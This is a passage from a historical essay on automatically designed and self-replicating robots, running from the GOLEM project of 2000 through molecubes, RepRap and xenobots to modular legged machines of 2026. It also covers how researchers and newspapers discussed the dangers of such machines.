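On 31 August 2000, nearly five months after Joy's article, the journal *Nature* published the experiment that gave newspapers their "self-designing robot". Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, described a computer program that started from nothing and designed crawling machines, which a 3D printer then made in plastic. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack were computer scientists at Brandeis University, near Boston. They called the program GOLEM, for Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics. (A golem, in Jewish legend, is a clay figure that somebody brings to life.)

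Other researchers had evolved whole creatures, but these existed only in simulation. Pollack's group had evolved Lego structures, but these did not move and people had to assemble them. As far as Lipson and Pollack knew, nobody had connected artificial evolution to an automatic building machine before.

Lipson and Pollack's motive was partly economic. Teams of engineers design robots slowly and at great cost, so a new robot is profitable only if a company can sell it in bulk. They thought this was possible only for toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines. If a program could design robots cheaply, it might be worth making one for a single job.

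### How the program searched

GOLEM had three kinds of building block. Bars met at ball joints and could form any framework, rigid or floppy. Linear actuators were bars that a motor could lengthen or shorten. Artificial neurons, simple units that respond to weighted signals from one another, controlled the actuators. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movements but not react to their surroundings. Lipson and Pollack deliberately kept the blocks simple, because more elaborate ones would have brought more of an engineer's ideas into the robots' designs.

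The program stored each robot as a list of numbers. The list gave the position of every joint, the joints that each bar connected, the bar's length and stiffness, the threshold of each neuron and the strength of its connections, and which neuron drove which bar. It began with 200 robots that had no bars and no neurons at all. Then it repeated four steps:

1. It picked a parent at random, favouring robots in proportion to their fitness.
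2. It copied the parent's list and mutated the copy.
3. It simulated the new robot and measured how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. That distance was its fitness.
4. It put the new robot in the place of another, chosen at random.

The program applied each kind of mutation independently, with a fixed probability, and always made at least one change:

| Mutation | Probability |
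|---|---|
| Slightly change the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection | 0.1 |
| Split a joint in two and add a small bar, or split a bar in two and add a joint | 0.03 |
| Attach a neuron to a bar, or detach one | 0.03 |
| Add or remove a small dangling bar or an unconnected neuron | 0.01 |

A run usually lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated tests. No robot moved for the first several tens of generations. Bars or neurons alone gave a robot no fitness, because to move it needed both a network whose output changed over time and a connection from that network to a bar. Selection had nothing to favour until some robot acquired both by chance. Lipson and Pollack also tried other rules for choosing parents and replacing robots, and several worked equally well, so the result did not depend on one particular set of rules.

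The simulator allowed only slow movement, in which the robot would stay balanced if it froze at any instant. Robots could crawl or walk this way but not jump. Such movement is also easier to reproduce in a real machine because momentum hardly matters. Lipson and Pollack added random noise so that the program would not settle on designs that worked only under perfect conditions.

Some of the robots had features that nobody had specified. One was symmetrical, although the program did not reward symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that symmetrical machines tend to move in a straight line and so cover more ground. Many of the robots had spare parts with no obvious function, perhaps because spares make a robot less likely to be ruined by a bad mutation.

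When Lipson and Pollack ran the search on 16 processors at once, simple robots gained an odd advantage. They took less time to simulate than complicated ones, so they finished their tests sooner and had more offspring, regardless of how well they crawled. The NASA team had predicted something like this in 1980, when it argued that machines that put more into reproduction would outnumber those that did their work. Here the pressure came from differences in simulation time, and Lipson and Pollack noted that they could remove it by making every robot in a generation wait for the rest. The effect is evidence for the worry about undirected change, but it also shows that the problem is much easier to fix while the whole population is in a computer's memory.

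### Three robots in plastic

Lipson and Pollack built three of the successful designs. Each design was only a set of points and lines, so a second program added thickness, ball joints and housings for motors. A commercial printer then made each body in one piece from layers of melted plastic, with the balls already inside their sockets and thin plastic supports that snapped when the robot first moved. People pushed in standard motors, and a small computer chip ran the evolved neural network.

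| Robot | Distance in simulation | Real distance, adjusted for size | Real distance as measured | Printing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 35 cm | 22 hours |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 18 cm | 12 hours |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 15 cm | 18 hours |

The adjustment is there because the printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones. All the distances are for 12 cycles of the network.

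The Tetrahedron, which bent like a hinge and pushed a central bar against the floor, matched its simulation almost exactly. The Arrow, which had seven neurons, pushed with two side limbs while it drew in its middle, then did the reverse. It covered a little over a third of the predicted distance. The Pusher held its body off the floor and pushed itself along with an actuator, and it covered just over a quarter of the predicted distance. The limbs of the Arrow and the Pusher slipped because the simulator's model of friction was wrong.

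The Pusher was the best of the three robots in simulation and the Tetrahedron the worst, but on a real floor the Tetrahedron easily did best. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect from a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs, including any that score well because of a mistake in the scoring.

*The GOLEM Project*, a conference paper by Pollack and Lipson (2000), states that the printed creatures "faithfully reproduce the performance of their virtual ancestors". According to the table, one of the three did. The *Nature* paper makes the weaker claim that the robots reproduced their ancestors' *behaviour*, which is fair because all three moved by the same mechanical principle as in the simulation.

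### What people still did

Lipson and Pollack wrote that, apart from snapping in the motors, people had only to tell the simulation what kinds of thing the printer could make. This reasonably describes the work on one robot once everything else was ready, but the preparation took more work. People chose the goal, wrote the program and supplied its model of the physical world, down to the stiffness and density of the plastic. They drew the standard bar, joint and motor housing that the second program fitted to each design, and they picked which of the winners to print. They also provided the printer, plastic, motors and controller chips, all of which came from other people's factories.

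The computer, not the researchers, decided how many limbs a robot should have, where its joints should go and in what order it should move them. This was a considerable achievement for 2000. Molloy (2000), in *The Golem Project*, copied the project's web page to a mailing list that October. The page described the robots as the first to be "robotically designed and robotically fabricated". That is accurate if a desktop computer and a printer count as robots, but a reader could easily take it to mean that one crawling machine had designed another.

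### "A primitive replicating robot"

A statement near the end of the *Nature* paper could lead to a similar misreading. Lipson and Pollack wrote that the design program, the program that thickened the designs, and the printer together "form a primitive replicating robot".

The researchers used "replicate" in an unusual sense. The conference paper describes the creatures as replicating "into reality", and a caption in *Nature* calls the printing a physical replication process. The original is the design in the computer and the copy is the plastic body, so any printer replicates in this sense when it prints a file.

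The phrase also has a more serious justification. Lipson and Pollack compared a living thing to a design process that controls its own chemical factories. They argued that artificial creatures could not sustain their own evolution until machines both designed and made them. GOLEM automated most of the design and manufacture of one simple kind of robot, so they could see it as a crude version of such a system.

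GOLEM was still not self-replicating, because it produced crawlers rather than another GOLEM. The Arrow had only a network of seven neurons for moving its limbs. It lacked the builder and the tape that von Neumann's machine passed on, so it could not make another Arrow, let alone a printer. Designs passed mutations to their offspring in the simulation, but the printed robots had no offspring and contributed less to the next generation than even the fuse-pushing robot in the NASA report.

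Freitas and Merkle report that Lipson and Pollack said they were a long way from a 3D printer that could print another 3D printer, which full self-replication would require. Their printer cost $50,000, which was cheap at the time. A printer costing $2 million or $10 million could have made bigger robots out of stronger material, but it would have brought them no closer to self-replication, because a more expensive printer is even harder to copy.

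Lipson's next project also shows that he did not claim GOLEM had achieved the fully autonomous fabrication of complete systems. In 2002, by then at Cornell University, he led a six-month study for NASA of a factory that would travel to another planet, build robots there from plans sent from Earth, and extend itself. The study's abstract, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, describes such fabrication as a challenge "that has not been addressed before".

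The phrase "automatic design and manufacture" in the paper's title was nearly accurate, but "replicating robot" was wrong, and it was an unfortunate phrase to print in the year of Joy's article.

### One clause about danger

The paper's only remark about safety takes up half a sentence. Lipson and Pollack wrote that there are "many, many further steps before this technology could become dangerous", citing Joy. In the rest of the sentence, they argued for going ahead, on the grounds that artificial systems must leave the simulation and learn, evolve and affect the real world directly if they are to become part of it.

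*Nature* received the manuscript on 6 March 2000 and accepted it on 27 June. Joy's article came out between those dates, so Lipson and Pollack probably added the citation while revising. They thought his argument deserved a reply, though a very short one. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reported at the time that they considered Joy's gloomy scenario very far from reality.

The clause is plainly right about the robots of 2000. A plastic crawler that has no senses, covers 35 centimetres and needs a laboratory to build it is a danger to nobody. The clause is hard to assess as a claim about the technology, because Lipson and Pollack did not say what the steps were or which danger they led to.

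They did, however, list the steps they hoped to see. The evolutionary process would eventually have to take account of how its robots performed in the real world. Printers would use several materials and embed circuits and actuators in the body, so people would no longer have to snap in the motors. Simulation and work on very small machines would also advance. They wrote in the paper's last sentence that all this might lead to the self-sustaining progress that Moravec had called "escape velocity". They cited his book *Robot* for this, one of the two books that had frightened Joy.

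A few lines after the reassurance, Lipson and Pollack said they hoped that progress would come to sustain itself. The two passages are consistent, since something can be both distant and desirable. But the system's limits were the protection in 2000, and the research programme aimed to remove them. A reader who accepted the paper's account of the future had some reason to ask at what step people should become careful. Lipson and Pollack could have usefully answered this in a line or two, for instance by saying that people should start to worry once a printer could make most of its own parts.

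The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for part of the work, but this is weak evidence of a military purpose because DARPA has long funded general computing research. Pollack, Lipson and colleagues also described a modest aim in *First Three Generations of Evolved Robots*, where they expected to arrive at custom machines for short-term use on specific tasks. Such machines could have military as well as civilian uses, but any cheap design tool can be misused in this way, and the problem is unrelated to self-replication.

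### Automatic design since 2000

*Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* (Pollack, Hornby and colleagues, 2003) places GOLEM in the middle of a series, between the Lego structures and a set of modular robots. For the modular robots, the program evolved a compact set of rules, more like DNA, for generating a body.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge took one of the steps that Lipson and Pollack had asked for by using feedback from real machines. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots* (Rosendo, von Atzigen and Iida, 2017) describes a robot that built small "child" robots and a program that used their real-world performance to choose what to try next. This avoids the friction problem, because a real floor has the right friction.

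The Cambridge robot also came nearer to the popular idea of a machine that makes machines. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, an article for general readers, Iida called an earlier version a "mother" and wrote that its children were too simple to become mothers themselves, though he saw no reason why this could not change. He began his discussion of danger with the purpose of the research, which was to understand creativity, but the simplicity of the children is a much better reason not to worry.

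Meanwhile, the search became far quicker. Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University, with colleagues elsewhere, replaced random mutation with gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. Random mutations are guesses, and most don't improve the robot. Gradient descent works backwards through the simulation to calculate how a small change to each part of the body would have affected the robot's speed. The program can then adjust all the parts at once to make the robot faster.

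In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) began with a flat block containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle, scattered at random. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the block had become a robot that moved half its own length per second. GOLEM had needed about 100,000 simulations, although the comparison is loose because the two programs were designing very different things. The team repeated the process from 99 other random starts, and the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. The robots kept growing legs, though the program had no instructions to produce them. The speed fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and to 0.08 when it could only move the muscles.

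The manufacturing was, if anything, less automated than before. People printed moulds, filled them with silicone rubber, waited for it to set and sealed two halves together. The finished robot had no motor, battery or chip, and moved when an external valve pumped air in and out of it. It crept between two rails on a surface the team had dusted with cornstarch to make the friction match the simulation. But it moved significantly farther than a robot the program had not optimised.

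In its news release *Instant Evolution* (2023), Northwestern Engineering called the program the first AI capable of designing new robots that work in the real world, though GOLEM has a fair claim to being first. Matthews and colleagues made that kind of claim only about the program's speed. Lipson, who was not involved, told Scientific American in *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* that many questions remained but that the work was "a huge step forward". DARPA had again paid for part of it.

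Kriegman's group has produced the strongest physical result so far. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, started from a module that is already a small robot. It is a ball with two rods sticking out, and the ball contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a circuit board. On its own, a module can roll, turn and jump. People can bolt five modules together into about a hundred billion different designs.

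To search the possible designs, the team trained a neural network to compress each design into eight numbers. A second program estimated which combinations of these numbers looked promising, tested them in simulation and revised its estimates. Each candidate body learned to walk by trial and error before the program scored it. The team then assembled three of the designs, with three, four and five modules, and a four-legged one that people had designed.

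All four walked outdoors over brick, grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. They could not see the ground, but unlike GOLEM's crawlers, they could sense and correct their own movements. The three computer-made designs ranked in the same order of speed on a real floor as in simulation, which GOLEM's three had not. This was partly because the team had randomly varied friction, weights and other properties during training, so a design could not gain much by exploiting one incorrect value.

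The machines became famous for surviving damage. The work appeared in the journal *PNAS* on 6 March 2026, according to Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*. By June, Howard (2026) was comparing the machines to the Terminator in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*. But the physical machine that kept going after the team cut off its limbs was the four-legged one, and a person had designed its body.

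Yu and colleagues state that their machines cannot take in new modules by themselves, repair themselves or copy themselves. They do suggest that variety among such robots would allow selection in the field, "artificial or natural", as among animals. But natural selection requires reproduction. Because these robots cannot copy themselves, a design that outlasts the others on a rocky shore will become more common only if people build more of it.

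Much of the success also comes from the module. Lipson and Pollack wanted blocks so simple that they contained almost none of an engineer's ideas, and the resulting robot could barely crawl. Yu and colleagues put a great deal of engineering into each block, including a motor bought from Xiaomi, and used the program to work out how to join the blocks. That engineering lets the robots run, but they depend more heavily on factory-made parts than GOLEM's did, so the best automatic designs of 2026 are no closer to closure than the plastic crawlers of 2000.

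Most other work in the field is still simulated or limited to locomotion. The method in *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) designs bodies and controllers for twelve simulated tasks, including crawling, swimming and crossing rough ground. Research on designing soft robots mostly uses two-dimensional or coarse three-dimensional models, according to the review *Bio-Inspired Optimization in Soft Robot Design*. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) reports that systematic work on robots that handle objects is only beginning. For self-replication, the ability to handle objects matters more than speed, because a robot needs it to build another robot.

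## Robots that assembled copies of themselves, 2002 to 2008

The first robots that could handle parts well enough to build other robots came from an undergraduate course. In the spring of 2002, Gregory Chirikjian, a mechanical engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and his graduate student Jackrit Suthakorn had eight groups of students design robots that could assemble exact working copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle report that the students used LEGO kits to save time and steered the robots by remote control so that they could concentrate on the mechanics.

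The course rules encouraged designs with many simple parts, but the four most distinctive robots had only three to five parts each, and one part was always a ready-made controller. Much of the ingenuity went into pressing the parts together. One robot pushed its unfinished copy against the arena wall. Another used a tunnel with a wedge on its ceiling to force a connector into place. In one design, part of the copy could move before the rest was in place, so the copy helped assemble itself.

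The next robot worked without a human operator. In *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) wrote that to their knowledge nobody had built a fully autonomous self-replicating robot before. The robot had four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The team placed a second set of these parts at known positions on a two-by-three-metre surface. Blue lines marked the robot's path, and a silver spot marked where it should assemble the copy.

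Freitas and Merkle reprint the 24-step procedure. The robot follows a line until a light sensor detects the right tread. It grips the tread, turns until it finds the next line, follows that to the silver spot, and pushes the tread onto the copy's controller. Magnets and shaped blocks guide the pieces together. The robot then backs away and fetches the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Assembly takes 135 seconds. Twenty seconds later, the copy switches itself on, drives to the starting point and begins the same routine. In more than 20 trials, the robot fumbled slightly a few times because somebody had not placed a part properly.

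Suthakorn reported that all the copies could also make copies. The NASA team had called this the "fertility test" in 1980, and had expected a robot that could pass it to take about five years to build and cost between $5 million and $50 million. The Johns Hopkins group achieved a good part of that plan with LEGO. But according to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's robot was supposed to put together about two dozen subassemblies, then copy its own software onto a diskette and insert the diskette into the new machine. The Johns Hopkins robot copied no software. Suthakorn and Chirikjian (2006) make clear in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* that people had already installed the program in the copy's controller. In von Neumann's terms, the robot had a building unit but no tape to duplicate, so an error in its program could not pass to the next generation.

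Suthakorn and Chirikjian saw the ready-made controller as a gap, and in 2003 they set another class to work on it. The students built machines that copied a simple control circuit out of separate electronic components. In one machine, each component carried a black-and-white code. A reading head moved along the original circuit and fed its readings into that same circuit, which then released the matching component from a feeder. The components slid down a slope and formed a copy. The machine contained no list of instructions, so it copied in the way Laing had described in the 1970s. Suthakorn and Chirikjian believed that nobody had built such a machine before. Another group of students tried von Neumann's method, and after watching the attempts, Suthakorn and Chirikjian thought Laing's method was more robust and less complicated.

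These machines copied only the circuit, not the reading head or the feeders. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compared this to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest they live in. This definition is reasonable, but the "forest" here was a purpose-built machine several times more complicated than the circuit being copied.

Chirikjian's group later used simpler parts. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) described a robot that assembled six of these parts in surroundings that the team had only partly arranged in advance.

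### Cornell's molecubes

Lipson, whose GOLEM program had designed crawlers that could not copy themselves, later helped build the robot that made self-replication famous. *Self-reproducing machines*, a short paper by Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson in the May 2005 issue of *Nature*, introduced robots built from identical cubes called molecubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres wide and weighs 625 grams. Its two halves swivel against each other along a diagonal cut, and it contains a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets that can grip or release another cube. Because the cut is diagonal, a swivel changes the direction of part of a tower of cubes, so a straight tower can bend over at a right angle.

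The demonstration used a tower of four cubes. Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), gives the sequence:

1. The tower bends over and sets its top cube on the table. This cube becomes the base of the new robot.
2. The remaining three cubes bend to one side, pick up a fresh cube from a feeding point and place it on the base.
3. They repeat this with more cubes. A tower cannot reach across another tower of its own height, so the new robot has to take part in its own construction, and it finishes by standing itself up.

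The process took about two and a half minutes, according to the caption in *Nature*, which the blog post *Robotics* by pmokeefe (2005) reproduces. During that time, people only placed new cubes at the two feeding points, supplying four of the eight cubes in the final two towers. The experimenters also supplied electricity through contacts in the table, so a molecube robot that left the table would have stopped moving.

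Each cube already contained its motor, its magnets and the complete program for replication, so the robot copied only the arrangement, four cubes in a column. Chirikjian told Peter Weiss of Science News that the Cornell robot put complex parts together in a trivial way, and that building something complex from simple parts would be more impressive. He was right, though his own group's 2003 robot had a complete computer among its four parts. Other researchers were kinder, including Pollack, who had worked with Lipson on GOLEM and called the cubes a "tour de force of elegant engineering".

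### Replication as a matter of degree

Lipson did not claim that molecubes replicated in any absolute sense. He and Bryant Adams, a mathematics student at Cornell, had argued since 2003 that self-replication is a matter of degree. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) proposes comparing two futures of the same surroundings, one that starts with the system present and one that starts without it, and measuring how much of the system, or of anything close enough to it, exists later in each. The more difference the system's initial presence makes, the higher its "self-replicability".

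How well a system replicates depends as much on its surroundings as on the system itself. In Adams and Lipson's example, rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

The measure also does not depend on which robot does the work. Adams and Lipson imagine robots of type A, which can build type B and convert a B into a C, and robots of type C, which can convert a B into an A. No robot builds its own type, but an A can build two Bs and turn one into a C, which then turns the other into a new A. There are now more As than before, so by this measure A has replicated.

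On Adams and Lipson's account, a brick is a self-replicator if it is in a factory that automatically copies anything put into it. They accept this awkward consequence and hope that such trivial cases will get low scores. In one of their examples, the score behaves like log(*c* + *t*)/*t*, where *t* is time and *c* is a constant, so it falls towards zero. A formula like this comes from dividing the logarithm of a population's size by the time elapsed when the population grows by a fixed amount in each period. If the population doubled in each period, the score would not fall towards zero but would hold steady. The measure can therefore separate production at a fixed rate from exponential growth, a distinction that matters far more for safety than whether a machine counts as a replicator.

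A better question for anyone worried about these machines is where they can copy themselves. Molecubes replicate quickly on Cornell's table when the feeding points are full, and nowhere else. A score from one place is limited evidence of what would happen in another. Measurements of the tropical seaweed in Brown and Duguid's example, if taken only in aquariums, would not have shown how it could spread in the Mediterranean.

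### Evolving shapes that copy themselves

In 2007 the Cornell group combined self-replication with the kind of search that had produced the GOLEM robots. Designing the movements by hand was laborious, and evolving them in three dimensions was still too hard, so the team used two-dimensional arrangements of molecubes. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), a news article based partly on an interview with Victor Zykov, describes a two-stage search. The program first looked for a shape that could pick up nearby cubes and drop them where they would form an exact replica, then for a sequence of movements that would make the shape do so. The team ended up with three different robots that could build complete copies of themselves.

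The designs varied only in the computer, where a program searched for shapes that could make exact copies of themselves. Once a robot had its shape and movements, it could only repeat them, so the result was still not a machine that makes varied copies of itself.

Zykov imagined a future spacecraft carrying one or two assembled robots, with spare cubes in every free corner. If something unexpected went wrong, onboard software would evolve a body suited to the problem, and the robots would assemble it from the spares. He hoped this might prevent accidents like the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Such a system would design and build new robots without human help, but only as many as the spare cubes allowed.

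### A printer that leaves assembly to people

The Johns Hopkins and Cornell robots could put parts together but could not make them. In February 2004, Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, published *Wealth Without Money*, which proposed a 3D printer that would print parts for another printer and leave people to assemble them. He called it RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper".

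The machine pushes a plastic filament through a heated nozzle and builds up an object in layers. Bowyer's team chose this method partly because the machine had some chance of making the equipment for it. They ruled out printing methods that use lasers, which a printer was unlikely to be able to make, or inkjet heads, which were unlikely at least at first. The first production model, from 2007, had a frame of threaded steel rods joined by plastic parts from a commercial printer. The 2007 machine then printed the plastic parts for a second machine. On 29 May 2008 that second machine made its first part, a small belt tensioner for itself, in about twenty minutes.

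The RepRap printed 48 per cent of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up almost three-quarters of all parts, and including them lowers the share to 13 per cent. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) thought that a redesign could soon raise the 48 per cent figure to 67, and that new tools for printing resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic might eventually raise it to 94. The RepRap project's website later gave the share as 70 per cent.

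Counting parts makes the RepRap look more self-sufficient than it was, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. Even in Sells's most hopeful case, where the machine would make 94 per cent of its own parts, the other 6 per cent includes motors, a heating element and some of the electronics. It would still need an industry to produce these, as it did at 48 per cent.

One of Bowyer's two reasons for leaving assembly to people was practical. Machines can make accurate parts without tiring, but they are bad at handling tasks that a small child finds easy. An earlier project supports this. For his 2002 master's thesis, Matthew Moses built a machine from sixteen types of snap-together parts, and it could in principle assemble a copy of itself. But according to Jones, Haufe and colleagues in *RepRap*, the structure was too flexible, and somebody had to help it finish.

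His other reason came from biology. Nearly every living thing depends on other species to survive and reproduce, so Bowyer saw no point in making a machine on Earth do everything alone. He took flowers and insects as his model. Plants need insects to carry their pollen, and the insects get nectar in return. Similarly, people would assemble RepRaps and get useful goods made by the machines.

Bowyer and his colleagues considered other relationships that a replicating machine might have with people. They thought it could perhaps live on human waste, but that it would be "foolhardy to make ourselves the prey". Their choice of design affects safety, although they did not make it in response to a warning. A RepRap cannot multiply unless somebody decides, each time, to build another one. Changes to its design come from users who post improvements online, a process the team compared to breeding a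 Labrador from a wolf.

Other design choices reduced anyone's control over the machine. Bowyer used parts that were cheap and available everywhere, many of them from an ordinary hardware shop, so that no supplier could hold the machine back. He also gave the designs away under a free software licence. Bowyer (2006), in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, wrote that this meant nobody, "especially not me", could control the technology. Joy had wanted to withhold dangerous knowledge, and Kurzweil had favoured machines that depend on a central server for their instructions. Bowyer took the opposite view, and told Eureka, in *RPD makes itself heard*, that bad things tend to happen when only some people have access to a powerful technology. He was probably right about a plastic printer, but his argument would be a poor guide to a machine that one person could use to do serious harm.

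The first sale of a set of RepRap parts that one user had printed for others took place in Canada in November 2008, for a case of dark ale. Jones and colleagues (2011) put the total at about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Some of this growth came from two companies that sold versions with laser-cut parts, which could print parts for a RepRap but could not make much of themselves. The design spread because people wanted a cheap printer, whether or not another printer had made its parts.

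### What the builders wanted, and what they said about safety

The Johns Hopkins group wanted to use self-replicating robots to develop the Moon, as the title of its 2002 paper, *Self replicating robots for lunar development* (Suthakorn, Chirikjian and Zhou), indicates. In October 2003, NASA began funding a six-month study by Chirikjian of an automatic lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle quote the study's aim, which was to use lunar resources and carry them to low Earth orbit.

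Lipson was more interested in repair. In Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, he pointed out that engineers usually make robots last by making them sturdier, but that animals last longer because they heal. A robot on Mars could carry spare cubes and replace its broken ones. He also suggested using such robots to clear minefields and to work in places where a human could not survive to repair them. Self-replication is then an extreme form of self-repair, in which the robot replaces all of itself. Robots that only replace broken cubes do not increase in number, so most of what Lipson wanted did not require a growing population.

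Neither group said much about danger. Suthakorn and Chirikjian cite a report on NASA's 1980 study in their 2006 paper, but they do not discuss any of its questions about control. Cornell's announcement does not mention safety either. The GOLEM paper had cited Joy in half a sentence. The molecubes paper does not cite him, although newspapers had by then linked such robots to his fears.

The silence about safety is easy to defend for robots that needed a painted floor or a powered table. It is a little odd for the lunar project, because the NASA team had chosen the Moon partly as a safety measure. Lipson also told Weiss that he planned modules between a millimetre and a thousandth of a millimetre across. This was a natural point to discuss safety, because the NASA team had considered small replicators harder to control than large ones.

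Bowyer discussed the consequences at greater length, mostly in economic terms. He noted in 2006 that exponential growth must run into limits on resources, but did not consider whether anyone might want to stop it sooner. He expected RepRap, if it succeeded, to eliminate some industries completely, and welcomed this displacement because poor people would gain the means to manufacture things. He also predicted that people might use such machines to build drug synthesisers at home, and that some experimenters would accidentally poison themselves. That risk comes from what the machines can make, and would exist even if factories made every printer.

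### Xenobots and robot metabolism

In 2021 a team from Tufts, Harvard and the University of Vermont reported self-replication in xenobots, tiny machines made of living frog cells. Xenobots can move, and they gather nearby loose cells into piles that become new xenobots. Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) describes this as a form of reproduction that biologists had not seen in any animal or plant, though some molecules copy themselves in a similar way.

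A xenobot gathers loose frog cells into new clusters but does not make the cells, so it needs a supply of them, much as a molecube robot needs a supply of cubes. Unlike the cubes, the cells are alive and have their own energy supply and genes, so nobody has to provide a motor or a powered table. Some people doubt that a xenobot is a robot, or that gathering cells counts as replication, and Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reports on that dispute. Adams and Lipson's measure would address the second doubt by comparing the number of clusters in a dish that starts with a xenobot to the number in a dish that starts without one.

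This time the builders addressed the fear openly. The University of Vermont headed part of its announcement "Responding to Risk", acknowledged that some people might feel concern or even terror, and presented the work as an attempt to understand replication. The Conversation's *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* (2021) pointed out that xenobots live only a short time and copy themselves for only a few generations. It still urged regulators to weigh the risks because introduced organisms have damaged ecosystems before, which is a sensible reason to watch living machines more closely than plastic ones.

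*Robot Metabolism* (2024), a Columbia University study published in a journal in 2025, again used physical robots. Its robots consist of bar-shaped modules called Truss Links, and they grow by taking in more modules from their surroundings or from other robots. They can also reassemble themselves after an impact knocks them apart. In the experiment closest to replication, a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of links fold into another tetrahedron.

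The links came ready-made, so the robot again contributed only to their arrangement. In every physical experiment, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either by sending commands or by starting a prepared sequence. In this respect the Columbia robots were less independent than the LEGO robot of 2003, which fetched and joined its parts alone. The researchers nevertheless look forward to "self-sustaining robot ecologies", given a continued supply of robot material. A robot that takes parts from another robot does not increase the total number of parts, since each must first come from a factory, although the idea sounds alarming.

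No one has yet built a robot that copies itself from raw materials. *Robotic Self-Replication*, a 2019 review of the field by Moses and Chirikjian, still treats this as a goal and discusses the principles needed to achieve it. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has tried to print the motors and electronics that RepRap has to buy, using materials available on the Moon. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls these attempts preliminary but concludes that physical self-replicating machines are "within reach", which seems optimistic because the electronics are unfinished. Unlike most people who work on such hardware, Ellery has also written a paper about control. Universe Today reports that he proposes limiting the number of times a machine can copy itself, which is similar to the generation counter that the NASA team suggested in 1980.

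## How newspapers, readers and roboticists described the danger

Journalists compared the Brandeis robots with the Terminator before *Nature* published the experiment. In May 2000, New Scientist's *A droid for all seasons* asked readers to imagine an automaton that could "design itself, assemble itself and even kill itself". The magazine said the droid was not the liquid-metal robot of *Terminator 2*, but that it could certainly build itself for a particular job. A computer and a printer actually did that work, and "kill itself" referred to melting the plastic down for reuse.

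Many more reporters covered the story when the paper came out at the end of August. The New York Times ran it on the front page, and the Hebrew version of its article was headlined *Scientists have succeeded in developing a robot that makes robots*. Fordahl (2000) covered the experiment for the Associated Press in *Robots Beget More Robots?*, and BBC News published *Robot learns to reproduce* (2000) the same day. Molloy (2000), in *System Creates 'Robotic Life'--Automatically*, sent extracts from the Washington Post's report to a mailing list. Traubman wrote *The natural selection of robotics* for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, and the University of Virginia's student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily, ran a feature titled *Science Fiction or reality*.

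| Report | Worry raised | People quoted | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Displacement, by a new breed of robots that competes with people | Joy, Pollack, Philip Husbands of the University of Sussex | Toy-like, 20 cm long, able only to crawl slowly |
| Associated Press (Fordahl) | None | Pollack, Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA, Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California | No sensors; people inserted the motors |
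| BBC News | None directly, but a picture of the Terminator | Pollack, Rodney Brooks of MIT | Nothing like the androids of fiction, which are many years off |
| Washington Post (Molloy) | Rogue robots, which Pollack ruled out | Pollack, Brooks | Simple creatures, not yet ready for uneven ground |
| Haaretz (Traubman) | Extinction, from Joy's article | Lipson, Brooks | Little plastic toys that can only walk |
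| The Cavalier Daily | All four | Three professors at the university | Minds "equivalent to a bacterium" |

All six told their readers that the robots were simple, so nobody who read past the headlines could have thought Brandeis had already built something dangerous. They differed over what the robots might lead to.

The New York Times reported that such robots might one day reproduce and build improved versions of themselves, and cited Joy, who said there are things that people can probably do but should not. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, printed a longer version of his remark, in which he said that people could kill living things with the pesticide DDT but would not dream of it. The example is odd because people sprayed DDT for decades before governments restricted it. Its history better supports regulating a technology after its harm is found than giving one up in advance. Joy did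 not explain in either version how a crawling robot, or its successors, would harm anyone.

One reader, John Clark, thought the doomsday tone of the Times report was almost as strong as in the paper's first story about Dolly, the cloned sheep (quoted in a reply by scerir, 2000, in *Aping Biology, Computer Guides Automated Evolution of a Robot*). In the Hebrew version, only a few sentences are alarming, and most of the text explains how the program worked. The story may have sounded grave more because of its front-page placement and Joy's name than because of its wording.

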